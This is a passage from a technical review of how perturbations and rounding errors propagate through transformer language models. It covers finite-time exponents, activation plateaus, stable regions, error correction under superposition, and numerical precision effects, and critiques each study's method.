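Li and colleagues report that shallow layers mostly make perturbations converge while deep layers make them diverge, nearly the reverse of the profile in Llama, where the early blocks respond most. Some of the disagreement comes from how they measured convergence. They changed one coordinate by 0.01 at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39 of Qwen2-14B, for the input "Cats are animals", and judged each position in the next layer's output separately. As noted earlier, a perturbation that spreads over many coordinates can look convergent by this measure even if its length doesn't shrink. Their result for shallow layers is therefore compatible with strong growth.

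The result for deep layers is harder to dismiss. A position counts as divergent only if it changes by more than the original perturbation, so 500 divergent positions imply that the perturbation became at least $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ times as long in one layer. Typical perturbations in Llama's late blocks can't grow nearly that much if those blocks are mostly identity. Several differences might account for this:

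- Li and colleagues kept the whole context, so a change could affect other tokens and the attention weights. Single-token Jacobians leave this out.
- They perturbed one coordinate, and coordinates differ. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates by the correlations between their activations. In trained OLMo, coordinates with links to several groups were amplified more than others in 24 of 32 layers, and in none before training. In Gemma the effect was reversed in 13 of 42 layers.
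- They introduced the perturbation at the layer under study. Jaca and colleagues, who saw perturbations shrink in the last layers, perturbed the embedding, so their perturbations had already passed through all the earlier blocks and pointed in directions that those blocks had produced.
- If the model ran with 16-bit numbers, rounding could matter. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a single rounding step is six times the size of the perturbation and would count as divergence. Longer streams in deeper layers would make this more frequent.

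Repeating the test with a smaller perturbation would check the last of these, and computing the length of the whole output difference would show whether the perturbation grew. Either way, the pattern is only a hint, because it comes from one sentence and very few coordinates.

The relative exponent also matters more in deep layers than these labels suggest. In Qwen2-14B, the stream's length grows quickly over the first ten layers, then at a slower rate of 0.075 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. It becomes about 130 times as long over the whole range, so a perturbation must have an average absolute exponent of about 0.125 per layer to stay the same size relative to the stream. Aubry and colleagues found that this exponential growth appears during training in most of the models they studied, whereas untrained models add steps of roughly equal length. Training therefore widens the gap between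 absolute and relative exponents.

### Does "chaos" describe a finite stack?

Li and colleagues conclude that large language models are chaotic systems. They base this on the divergent positions and on an experiment in which they set the 5 per cent of activations closest to zero in every layer to exactly zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese fell by over 20 per cent, which they interpret as sensitivity to initial conditions.

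But this experiment perturbs all 40 layers, not just the initial condition. If the activations have a Gaussian distribution, the deleted activations account for about 0.8 per cent of the stream's length. Forty unrelated errors of that size add up to about 5 per cent even without growth between layers. The model may well be sensitive to an error of 5 per cent, but that sensitivity isn't evidence of exponential growth.

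A more basic objection is that the concept of chaos is hard to apply to a stack of 32 blocks. Farid's glossary defines chaos as bounded, aperiodic motion with sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and every part of this definition is a problem here. The residual stream vector gets longer across the blocks, with no evident bound. Aperiodic motion never repeats, but we can't tell whether a system would repeat if it stops after 32 steps. Each block is also a different map, so there is no single rule with long-run behaviour to classify. *transformer dynamics a neuro inspired approach to mechinterp*, which treats the residual stream as a dynamical system, also grants that transformers have no explicit computation over time. Li and colleagues acknowledge the different maps and the finite number of layers, but still conjecture that the early layers approach fixed-point attractors and the deeper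 ones strange attractors. An attractor is a set that trajectories approach as a rule is applied again and again, so this conjecture goes well beyond what a perturbation over one layer can support.

Finite-time exponents are well defined for any product of matrices, even if the matrices differ. Farid notes that a perturbation of size $\delta$ reaches size one after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda$ steps, where $\Lambda$ is the exponent. At 0.58 per layer, a worst-case perturbation of one millionth would need 24 layers, twice as many as Pythia-160M has. Farid therefore replaces attractors and Lyapunov exponents with finite-time versions for the forward pass, and adds that no sharp phase transition can occur over so few steps. In a survey of about 200 papers, Farid found none on periodic orbits or period doubling across layers.

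So the exponents are legitimate, but their sign is a poor test of chaos. In a model with LayerNorm before every sublayer, such as Pythia, the largest exponent of the whole stack can't be negative, whatever the weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any sublayer's output, and the skip connections carry the added constant unchanged to the last layer. The largest singular value of the cumulative Jacobian is therefore at least one, so this test could never classify such a model as ordered.

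A better test is whether the exponent stays the same when a model has more layers. In a chaotic system it would, and the total growth would increase exponentially with depth. But Pythia-160M has twice as many layers as Pythia-70M and about half the exponent, so the worst-case growth over the whole stack is roughly the same in both models, around 200 before training and around 1,000 after it. The networks of Storm and colleagues, which had no attention or skip connections, had a similar limit on their total stretching. Two models that also differ in width can't establish a law, but larger Pythia models have public weights, and measuring them the same way would show whether the total stays roughly the same.

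## Perturbations of realistic size: activation plateaus and stable regions

A Jacobian describes perturbations so small that the model responds to them linearly. Researchers often make much larger ones when they replace a residual stream vector with an approximation, or add a vector to steer the model towards a topic. These changes can be a sizeable fraction of the distance between the vectors of two unrelated texts. At this scale, a perturbation's growth depends on its size as well as its direction.

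### The response to one displaced vector

In the basic experiment, a researcher moves one token's residual stream vector at an early layer, runs the remaining layers and records how far the output has moved. Repeating this for longer and longer moves gives a curve. The vector can move in a straight line, or it can rotate so that its length stays the same:

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\,\|a\|\,d,$$

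where $a$ is the original vector and $d$ is a unit vector at right angles to it. A rotation by $\theta$ moves the vector by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its length, so 40° amounts to a relative perturbation of 68 per cent.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks. They used 10-token pieces of web text and moved the last token's vector between the first and second blocks. They measured the effect mainly by the KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and rises as they shift. When they moved the vector in a random direction, the KL divergence barely changed until the vector had rotated by about 40°. This flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started from artificial vectors, drawn at random with the mean and covariance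 of real activations, the divergence rose immediately.

Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence, which for small changes is proportional to the square of the change in the logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). Even if the logits changed linearly with the angle, the KL divergence at 10° would be about one-sixteenth as large as at 40°. The artificial starting points control for this, and the effect also appears in the distance between late activations, which isn't squared. But the artificial vectors are unlike anything the model normally processes, and Heimersheim and Mendel concede that the comparison may only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on such inputs.

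They also found that moving towards the activation of another text changed the output sooner than moving towards a random vector, which suggested that the model has sensitive directions. This result depends heavily on how the random vector is chosen. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space had much less effect than directions with the covariance of real activations. Lee (2024) then found that the baselines were flawed because the perturbation directions subtracted the original activation.

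In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a baseline without this flaw. It also changed a result about sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation by a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Earlier work had found that the approximation errors shifted the output far more than random perturbations of the same size, but the errors no longer looked unusual against the new baseline. In an update to their post, Heimersheim and Mendel say they are less confident in the sensitive directions, since the baseline may explain much of the difference.

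### From one real activation to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations. They ran two prompts and recorded the last token's vectors, $A$ and $B$, after the first block. Then they ran the first prompt again with a point on the line between $A$ and $B$ in place of $A$, and measured

$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A+\alpha(B-A)) - F(A)\|$$

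for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Here $F$ gives the last token's residual stream after the final block. A linear model would produce a straight line.

Two of the prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". For this pair, the curve in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump in between. For two prompts about a dusty book that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that the space of activations divides into stable regions, where small changes hardly affect the output, and that the output changes abruptly at the boundaries between them. If so, the first two prompts lie in different regions and the last two in the same one.

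The evidence that stable regions match meaning comes from three similar and three dissimilar prompt pairs. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because a more capable model makes distinct predictions even for similar prompts.

The evidence on size and training is broader, covering 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token excerpts from English books and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. With random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. In a two-dimensional slice through three activations of OLMo-7B, the output at first varied smoothly, but training produced patches of nearly constant output with sharp borders. Because the excerpts in each pair differ in every token, placing $B$ in the first prompt's context creates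 a combination that no real text would produce.

A plateau requires a steep section elsewhere on the line, because the output still has to cover the full distance $d(1)$. If the first and last 40 per cent of the line together account for only a tenth of the change, the middle fifth has to be 4.5 times as steep, on average, as if the output changed at a constant rate. The classifiers of Storm and colleagues likewise stretched perturbations most near the boundary between classes.

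Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They also suggest that the stable regions are much larger than the pieces on which a network with ReLU units is exactly linear, because a line between two prompts seemed to cross only one region boundary. Many MLP units probably switched on or off along that line, although they didn't count how many.

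### MLPs produce the plateaus

Follow-up experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, found that no single layer is responsible for the plateaus. The flat parts became flatter and the jump steeper with each further block. Plateaus also appeared when the interpolation began late in the model, although early blocks sharpened them more than late ones.

The experimenters then froze either the attention sublayers or the MLPs in every block, replacing each sublayer's output with its average over the interpolation so that it no longer varied with position on the line. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The Frobenius norm of the MLP Jacobians was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary, where more hidden units also switched between positive and negative outputs.

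This rules out attention only for changes to the last token. Earlier tokens cannot attend to the last one, so their vectors stay fixed and little of attention's input changes. A change to an early token could spread through attention in ways this experiment's design excludes.

The Jacobians in the previous section came from the activations of real texts, which tend to lie on plateaus. The Jacobians' exponents may therefore understate how fast a perturbation grows near a boundary.

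### Normalisation, softmax and the choice of measure

Normalisation alone could bend the curves. On a straight line between two vectors of equal length, the vector at the midpoint is shorter than those at the ends, so a step of the same size turns it further. If the end vectors are at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, and if they are 120° apart, four times as fast. Equal steps along the line therefore change the normalised vector slowly near the ends and faster near the midpoint.

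Several controls limit how much this can explain. Random networks have the same normalisation but almost no plateaus. The experiments on GPT-2 Large used spherical interpolation, which turns the vector at a constant rate. They also tested a version of the model without LayerNorm, and its curves were nearly the same as the original's. But that version was made by fine-tuning an ordinary model to work with a linear replacement for LayerNorm, so its weights may have retained plateaus that LayerNorm had helped to create.

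The softmax at the output can also hide changes. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits differ by 10, the likelier one has a probability of 99.995 per cent, and reducing the difference to 8 lowers this only to 99.97 per cent. Janiak and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the residual stream before the softmax. The softmax inside attention could saturate in the same way, but if that caused the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, freezing attention should have changed them, and it did not.

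The concern about the choice of measure is harder to dismiss in general. A few very large coordinates can dominate the distance between two residual streams, or make the relative change look small if they stay constant. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of text corruption to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models and compared the effects on outputs, hidden states and attention heads. They found that output measures missed some differences between the kinds of corruption, and they warn against judging robustness by one measure. The concern is weaker for activation plateaus, which Heimersheim and Mendel report with KL divergence, distance and cosine similarity.

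### Why superposition would require error correction

The plateaus might have a function. Many interpretability researchers assume superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, so an active feature slightly changes the readings of the others.

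This interference can be considerable. Two random directions in a space of $D$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt D$. If $k$ features are active at strength one, an inactive feature has a spurious reading of about $\sqrt{k/D}$. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 100 active features would give a spurious reading of about 0.36.

A model that only stores features can tolerate such noise, but errors accumulate if each layer computes new features from noisy ones. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) draw on earlier theoretical work concluding that computing in superposition requires error correction, which means the network has to suppress small readings and let large ones through.

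Such a threshold would produce both the plateaus and the sensitive directions. In GPT-2 small, a random perturbation of length one changes the reading of a typical feature by about 0.036, so a random perturbation can be quite long before any reading crosses the threshold. A perturbation along a feature's own direction changes that feature's reading by its full length, so the reading crosses the threshold at a much shorter length.

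A commenter on the post by Heimersheim and Mendel objected that a model without superposition would give the same results if it represented concepts as directions and worked correctly. The reply was that explaining the results still requires some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition needs. Plateaus alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### Pure directions and mixtures

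Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a narrower prediction. If each feature has its own threshold, a perturbation split between two features should have less effect than one of the same length along either feature alone.

They built their main set of candidate features from contrasting prompts. For gender, they averaged the difference between activations over at least 30 pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 pure directions this way, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly at right angles. A mixed direction has the form $\cos\varphi\,d_1+\sin\varphi\,d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are one of these pairs, adjusted slightly to be exactly perpendicular.

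In the main experiment, they rotated activations at layer 2 of Google's 42-layer Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. For each direction, they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the angle at which this change reaches a threshold. The threshold for a pair was half the largest change that the less effective of its two pure directions could cause.

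To summarise the angles, they assume that the response to a perturbation $v$ depends only on

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i^{\top}v|^p,$$

where $f_i$ are the privileged directions and $w_i$ their sensitivities. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, the angle $\theta$ for a mixture satisfies

$$\Big(\frac{\sin\theta\cos\varphi}{\sin\theta_1}\Big)^p+\Big(\frac{\sin\theta\sin\varphi}{\sin\theta_2}\Big)^p=1.$$

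This is the equation of an ellipse for $p=2$, and the curve approaches a rectangle as $p$ increases. If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle, an even mixture requires a sideways displacement $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as either direction alone. This factor is 1 for $p=2$, 1.12 for $p=3$ and 1.41 if the thresholds are completely independent ($p \to \infty$).

| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra displacement for an even mixture (calculated from the median) |
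|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 4.6% |
| MELBO: optimised to change later activations the most | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.6% |
| Dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3.1% |
| Principal components of the activations | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | −0.5% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.3% |
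| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.3% |

All three kinds of candidate features have exponents above 2, and the controls have exponents close to 2. The strictest control is the differences between randomly paired texts, because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only a common concept. But the effect is small. A perturbation split between two features must be only about 5 per cent larger to have the same effect, while the sensitivities of individual directions, measured by KL divergence, differ by a factor of up to about 70.

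The result held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the measure, the threshold and the source of the texts, and when they repeated the test on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent for contrasting prompts stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated the directions of a pair towards random ones, the mean exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also found plateaus in a Gemma model, which is a little surprising because Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception, but the two experiments moved the activations differently.

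The true exponents could be higher if contrasting prompts find the features only approximately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by applying the method to an artificial two-layer network that uses 1,024 neurons to denoise 4,096 to 16,384 known features. The exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. They put little weight on the exact values because the network is so unlike a language model.

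An exponent above 2 would matter for superposition because a response with $p=2$ depends on a quadratic form, $v^{\top}Mv$. The matrix $M$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions, so it cannot single out more features than there are dimensions. A Jacobian has the same limitation, since $\|Jv\|^2=v^{\top}J^{\top}Jv$. If models treat many more directions as special than the stream has dimensions, the effect can only be seen in their response to larger perturbations.

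The controls don't fully rule out that a linear response could produce a fitted exponent above 2. This would happen if the effects of the two directions partly cancelled downstream, because an even mixture would then have less effect than either pure direction. A cosine of about −0.09 between the two effects would produce an exponent of 2.3. A mix of positive and negative cosines would also inflate the mean exponent, because −0.2 gives about 3.0 and +0.2 gives 1.6. It wouldn't raise the median, which is above 2 for all three kinds of feature, so the cancellation would have to be systematic. That seems unlikely for the language directions, which all point away from English and should tend to reinforce each other. Reversing one direction in every pair would test for cancellation, because any cancellation would become reinforcement and the exponent would fall below 2.

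Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other explanations for plateaus, neither of which requires superposition. Training might make the model generally robust, or real activations might lie on a curved surface and the model might move them back to it after any small displacement. An exponent above 2 may be necessary for a feature, but it is not sufficient, since they report from preliminary work that searching for directions with the highest exponent doesn't find features.

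### Do displaced trajectories return?

If later layers correct errors, a displaced residual stream should return towards its original path. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), before their work on the model's Jacobians. They found the two directions in which the stream varies most across layers and texts, and laid a grid over the plane they span, typically with 10 by 10 points. For a single prompt, they replaced the stream at a chosen layer with the vector at each grid point and followed its path over the next 12 sublayers.

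The streams partly returned to their original path after displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. After displacements at layer 0, they often ended far from it, and displacements at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. The paper's abstract and discussion place the self-correction in the lower layers, which agrees with these results only if "lower" excludes layer 0.

Recovery may be poor at layer 31 because it is the last of the 32 blocks, so almost nothing remains to correct the error. At layer 0, the cause may be that the residual stream vector is still short, which makes a displacement of a given length much larger relative to it.

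The method has two further limits. Each replacement vector keeps only two coordinates and an overall average, so it deletes nearly everything the stream contained about the text. The method also measures the return only within the plane, not in the other 4,094 dimensions. In the full space, the displacement shrinks only if later updates oppose it. Measuring its length across all dimensions after each sublayer would show whether they do.

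Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, observed a related effect in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They added a vector for a concept to the residual stream at one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence they had changed. Its accuracy reached 88 per cent when they added the vector at layer 2, but fell to chance (10 per cent) beyond layer 8. They argue that attention needs several layers to carry the signal to the answer, while the stream recovers and the perturbation weakens. However, they used the same range of vector lengths at every layer, and the stream's own length grows with depth. Later perturbations were therefore smaller relative to the stream, which may explain part of the decline.

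### Noise in every token

Corrupting the text is a much larger perturbation than moving one vector. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) studies noise stability, the average of $f(X)f(Y)$ over pairs of inputs $X$ and $Y$ with correlation $\rho$. It measures how similar the outputs remain when noise affects every part of the input at once.

Their results on depth concern simplified networks without skip connections or normalisation. In an approximate calculation for a stack of ReLU layers, the stability settles at $2/(3\pi)\approx0.21$. Because stability is measured as a product, it also falls when the outputs get smaller, even if the differences between inputs don't grow. By their formula, the stability for two identical inputs drops from 1 to ½ in a single layer.

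Their more relevant result is that noise stability fell as a small 4-layer transformer learned to predict Wikipedia text, measured with about a quarter of the tokens replaced by random ones. Janiak and colleagues found that training made the response to small displacements flatter. Both can happen in the same model, because training has to make the model give different texts different outputs but can also reduce the effect of small errors around each text.

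### How local growth and flat outputs can coexist

Farid's measurements imply that a tiny perturbation can grow about a thousandfold in Pythia-160M, and Jaca and colleagues saw small perturbations grow rapidly in the first layers of another model. These results seem hard to reconcile with activation plateaus in the same kind of model.

The scale of the plots is part of the reason a curve can look flat while the perturbation grows. Suppose two activations are 50 apart at an early layer and 2,000 apart at the end. A perturbation of length 5 that grows to 20 has become four times as long, so its absolute exponent is positive. But 20 is only 1 per cent of the final distance, whereas a straight line would give 10 per cent, so the curve looks flat.

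Growth also depends on the perturbation's direction. The thousandfold figure is for the perturbation that grows most when all 16 tokens in Farid's contexts are perturbed together, a space of 12,288 coordinates. A random perturbation has only about 0.9 per cent of its length along that direction, so this component contributes a growth factor of about 9. Plateau experiments with random directions would therefore mostly miss the strongest growth.

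Perturbations may also grow in directions that have little effect on the output. The final normalisation removes any change parallel to the residual stream vector, and the output matrix may barely respond to changes in some other directions. The probabilities would then stay flat while the late residual stream changed a lot. This can't be the whole explanation, because the curves Janiak and colleagues measured are flat in the residual stream itself.

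Growth may also saturate as perturbations get larger. The function $0.01\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of up to 10, so it can stretch a perturbation of 0.00001 tenfold, but no perturbation can change its value by more than 0.02. A model with such fine ripples would be chaotic for tiny perturbations and flat for larger ones. Sampling 50 points between two activations is too coarse to resolve these ripples, because even the first step covers 2 per cent of the distance. The low MLP Jacobians on the plateaus of GPT-2 Large suggest that the model is insensitive there even to tiny perturbations, but they describe one sublayer at a time, not the whole stack.

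One experiment could separate these possibilities. It would perturb a real activation in a fixed direction, with the perturbation $\delta$ ranging in size from the smallest that rounding permits to the distance between the activations of two texts, and compare the change in the late residual stream with $J\delta$, the change predicted by the cumulative Jacobian. If the two match but the logits barely move, the expansion has little effect on the output. If the measured change falls well below the prediction as the perturbation gets larger, growth has saturated. If the two match across the whole plateau and $J\delta$ is small, the model responds weakly to perturbations in that direction. A sudden rise above the prediction would mark the boundary of the stable region.

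## Rounding errors as perturbations

The Lyapunov exponent is defined in the limit where the perturbation shrinks to zero, but a computer rounds every result to one of the finitely many numbers it can store. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. Between 1 and 2, it is about 0.0000001 in the 32-bit format FP32, 0.001 in the 16-bit format FP16, and 0.008 in BF16, the other common 16-bit format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which both 16-bit formats round to 1, while FP32 stores it with an error of only about $4\times10^{-8}$.

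Rounding also means that the order of additions can change a sum. In BF16, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because 257 lies halfway between the representable numbers 256 and 258 and rounds down each time. Adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. Different GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, so two runs of the same model on the same text can differ slightly.

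### Old errors and new ones

Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the computed residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the one that exact arithmetic would give. The block passes this error on through its Jacobian, and rounding the block's own results adds a fresh error $r_\ell$. If the errors are small,

$$e_{\ell+1} = J_\ell\, e_\ell + r_\ell, \qquad e_L = \sum_{\ell} J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell .$$

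A rounding error grows or shrinks like any other perturbation, but every layer adds a new one. Suppose the new errors all have the same length and point in unrelated directions. After 32 blocks, the total error is 5.7 times as long as a single new one if the blocks preserve lengths. It is 52 times as long if errors grow at a rate of 0.1 per block, and 2.3 times as long if they shrink at that rate.

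Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, bound the two contributions for a single function $f$. If $f$ stretches differences by at most a factor $K$, the error of the computed output is at most about

$$K\,u\,\|x\| + u\,\|f(x)\|,$$

where $u$ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from rounding one number ($2^{-11}$ in FP16 and $2^{-24}$ in FP32). A more precise format lowers $u$ but leaves $K$ unchanged. Wong and colleagues therefore distinguish errors of finite precision from the sensitivity of the function itself.

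Most of the programs that a GPU runs for a transformer's individual operations compute internally in FP32, then round their results to 16 bits for the next program. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that this rounding causes nearly all of the fresh error. Errors also arrive from earlier tokens, whose stored keys and values contain rounding errors.

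Zhu and colleagues found that the mean squared error in Qwen3-14B, measured against a full FP32 run, grows exponentially over the layers, and they conclude that the noise multiplies with depth. However, rounding errors also grow with the length of the residual stream vector. For example, if that length grew exponentially at a rate of 0.075 per layer, the squared length of new rounding errors would grow by 16 per cent per layer even if the layers did not amplify earlier errors.

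*TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding bugs in training software, reports that relative rounding errors in a GPT model with BF16 arithmetic stayed within a small constant times the format's precision. The tests went up to 128 layers, and Llama models gave similar results. At a relative exponent of 0.1 per layer, an error from the first layer would have grown by a factor of 360,000 over 128 layers. The result is weaker evidence if the weights had barely been trained, because theory predicts slow growth for random weights anyway.

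### Islam and colleagues' three regimes

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) claim in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that rounding makes language models chaotic. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in FP32. They moved an input embedding $x$ by a distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ and divided the resulting change in the final hidden state, just before the output matrix, by $\varepsilon$. The directions they tested included the Jacobian's right singular vectors, each of which the Jacobian scales by the corresponding singular value. For the prompt "The capital of France is", these singular values range from 615 down to about $3\times10^{-9}$.

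At $\varepsilon=0.1$, perturbations along singular vectors with larger singular values grew more, as expected. At $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, perturbations along singular vectors, single coordinates and a random direction all grew by similar amounts, and the growth became very large in the later layers. Islam and colleagues describe an "avalanche" in the early layers, where a tiny perturbation either vanishes completely or grows rapidly.

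A perturbation falls into one of three regimes, depending on its size. In the constant regime, the perturbation is so small that the output stays the same to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, rounding errors determine how far the output moves. In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation's own effect is larger than that of the rounding errors.

They also increased $\varepsilon$ in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the step size. The table shows these slopes and the drift, which is the furthest the output moved from its starting point. They used 100 prompts per dataset for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS.

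| Model | Prompts | Mean slope | Median slope | Largest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench (harmful requests) | 676,000 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA (general knowledge) | 263,000 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.015 |

### Why the slopes are not evidence of chaos

Because of rounding, most small steps in the input don't change the output, so the median slope is zero, but a few steps make it jump. A jump of $10^{-4}$ over a step of $10^{-10}$ has a slope of 1 million. If the step is a hundred times smaller, the same jump has a slope of 100 million, even though the model hasn't changed.

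The mean slope is less arbitrary, because smaller steps also produce more slopes of zero. With equal steps, the mean slope is the total distance the output travels, back and forth, divided by the length of the sweep. But almost all of this distance can be rounding noise. If the output jumps by $10^{-4}$ whenever the input moves by $3\times10^{-11}$, the mean slope is about 3 million, even if the ideal function has a slope of 1.

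A simple model reproduces all three regimes. It assumes that the ideal function stretches a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ by a factor of $\sigma$, and that the output acquires rounding noise of length $s$ as soon as the perturbation changes any stored number. The output difference is then zero for the smallest perturbations, about $s$ for larger ones, and about $\sigma\varepsilon$ once $\sigma\varepsilon$ exceeds $s$. With $s=10^{-4}$ and $\sigma=615$, that crossover is at $\varepsilon\approx1.6\times10^{-7}$. At $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, the noise is about 1,600 times as large as the stretched perturbation, even in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, so the singular values have no visible effect.

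Rounding also erases most of the perturbation's coordinates before the first block, so little of its original direction remains. If the embedding's coordinates are around 0.01, the FP32 numbers near them are about $10^{-9}$ apart. A random perturbation of length $10^{-10}$ shifts each of the 4,096 coordinates by only about $1.6\times10^{-12}$, so all of them round back to their old values except about ten that happen to be close to zero. This may explain why the largest perturbation that left the output unchanged had a length of about $10^{-10}$ along all 4,096 singular vectors, whatever their singular values.

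Islam and colleagues report two further results that support this explanation. First, the transitions between regimes depend on the number format: they moved to larger perturbations in BF16 and to much smaller ones in the 64-bit format FP64. Second, averaging over slightly different starting points removed the excess growth. A single measurement along the most stretched direction gave a growth factor above 900, although the maximum predicted by the Jacobian is 615. When ten or more noisy evaluations were averaged, the estimate settled near 600. The ideal function therefore seems to be smooth at this scale.

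Islam and colleagues measure the finite-precision program and say they make no claim about the ideal condition number, which is defined for a function of real numbers by letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero. They conclude that the size of the perturbation determines sensitivity "rather than Jacobian spectrum", but this holds only for perturbations too small to exceed the rounding noise.

The perturbation does grow by a factor of 615 over Llama's 32 blocks, which is an absolute exponent of 0.20 per block. If the vector's coordinates are around 0.01 at the input and around 1 at the output, the vector becomes about a hundred times as long. The perturbation then grows only about sixfold relative to the vector, which is an exponent of 0.06 per block.

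### When a rounding error changes the next token

Tiny errors reach the last layer, and they can change the output if the top two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted an embedding until the two highest logits were nearly equal and moved it by up to $10^{-8}$ in steps of $10^{-10}$. The top token differed in about 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring grid points, even in a plane that included the direction with the smallest singular value.

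Near-ties also occur in ordinary use. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16, always choosing the token with the highest logit. The two formats produced different texts for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the error accumulated over the 22 layers was no larger at the steps where the token changed than at other steps.

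The median margin between the two highest logits was about $10^{-5}$ where the texts diverged and 5.9 in matched prompts where they agreed. In 30 of the 59 diverging prompts, the two logits were exactly equal in BF16. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two close logits in that range often round to the same value.

When Du and colleagues recomputed only the multiplication by the output matrix in FP32 at steps with a small margin, the share of identical texts rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. A changed token is therefore poor evidence that a rounding error grew strongly across the layers.

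The size of the error still matters. Zhu and colleagues varied the error and found that answers to medical exam questions changed much more often once the error in the final hidden state passed a threshold. This is compatible with the result from Du and colleagues, who compared steps with similar errors and different margins, because a token changes when the error in the difference between two logits exceeds their margin.

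### A layer-wise theory of fragility

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, uses the recursion for $e_\ell$ to predict which layers contribute most to the final error. The theory bounds the fresh error of layer $\ell$ by $u M_\ell$, where $M_\ell$ adds up contributions from attention, LayerNorm and the remaining operations. Let $\rho_k$ be the largest singular value of the Jacobian of block $k$'s update, without the skip connection. To first order in $u$, the relative error at the output satisfies

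$$\frac{\|e_L\|}{\|x_L\|} \le u\sum_{\ell}\frac{M_\ell}{\|x_L\|}\prod_{k>\ell}(1+\rho_k).$$

The product assumes that every later block amplifies the error as much as it can. *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks generally grow exponentially with depth, while the error at each step is easier to control.

Baek also gives a stability condition for residual blocks, $\rho<1$. Under this condition, the block's linear approximation is invertible, and its condition number is at most $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 3 for $\rho=0.5$. Errors can still grow, because each block can stretch them by a factor of up to $1+\rho$. For 32 blocks with $\rho=0.5$, the upper bound on this growth is a factor of about 430,000.

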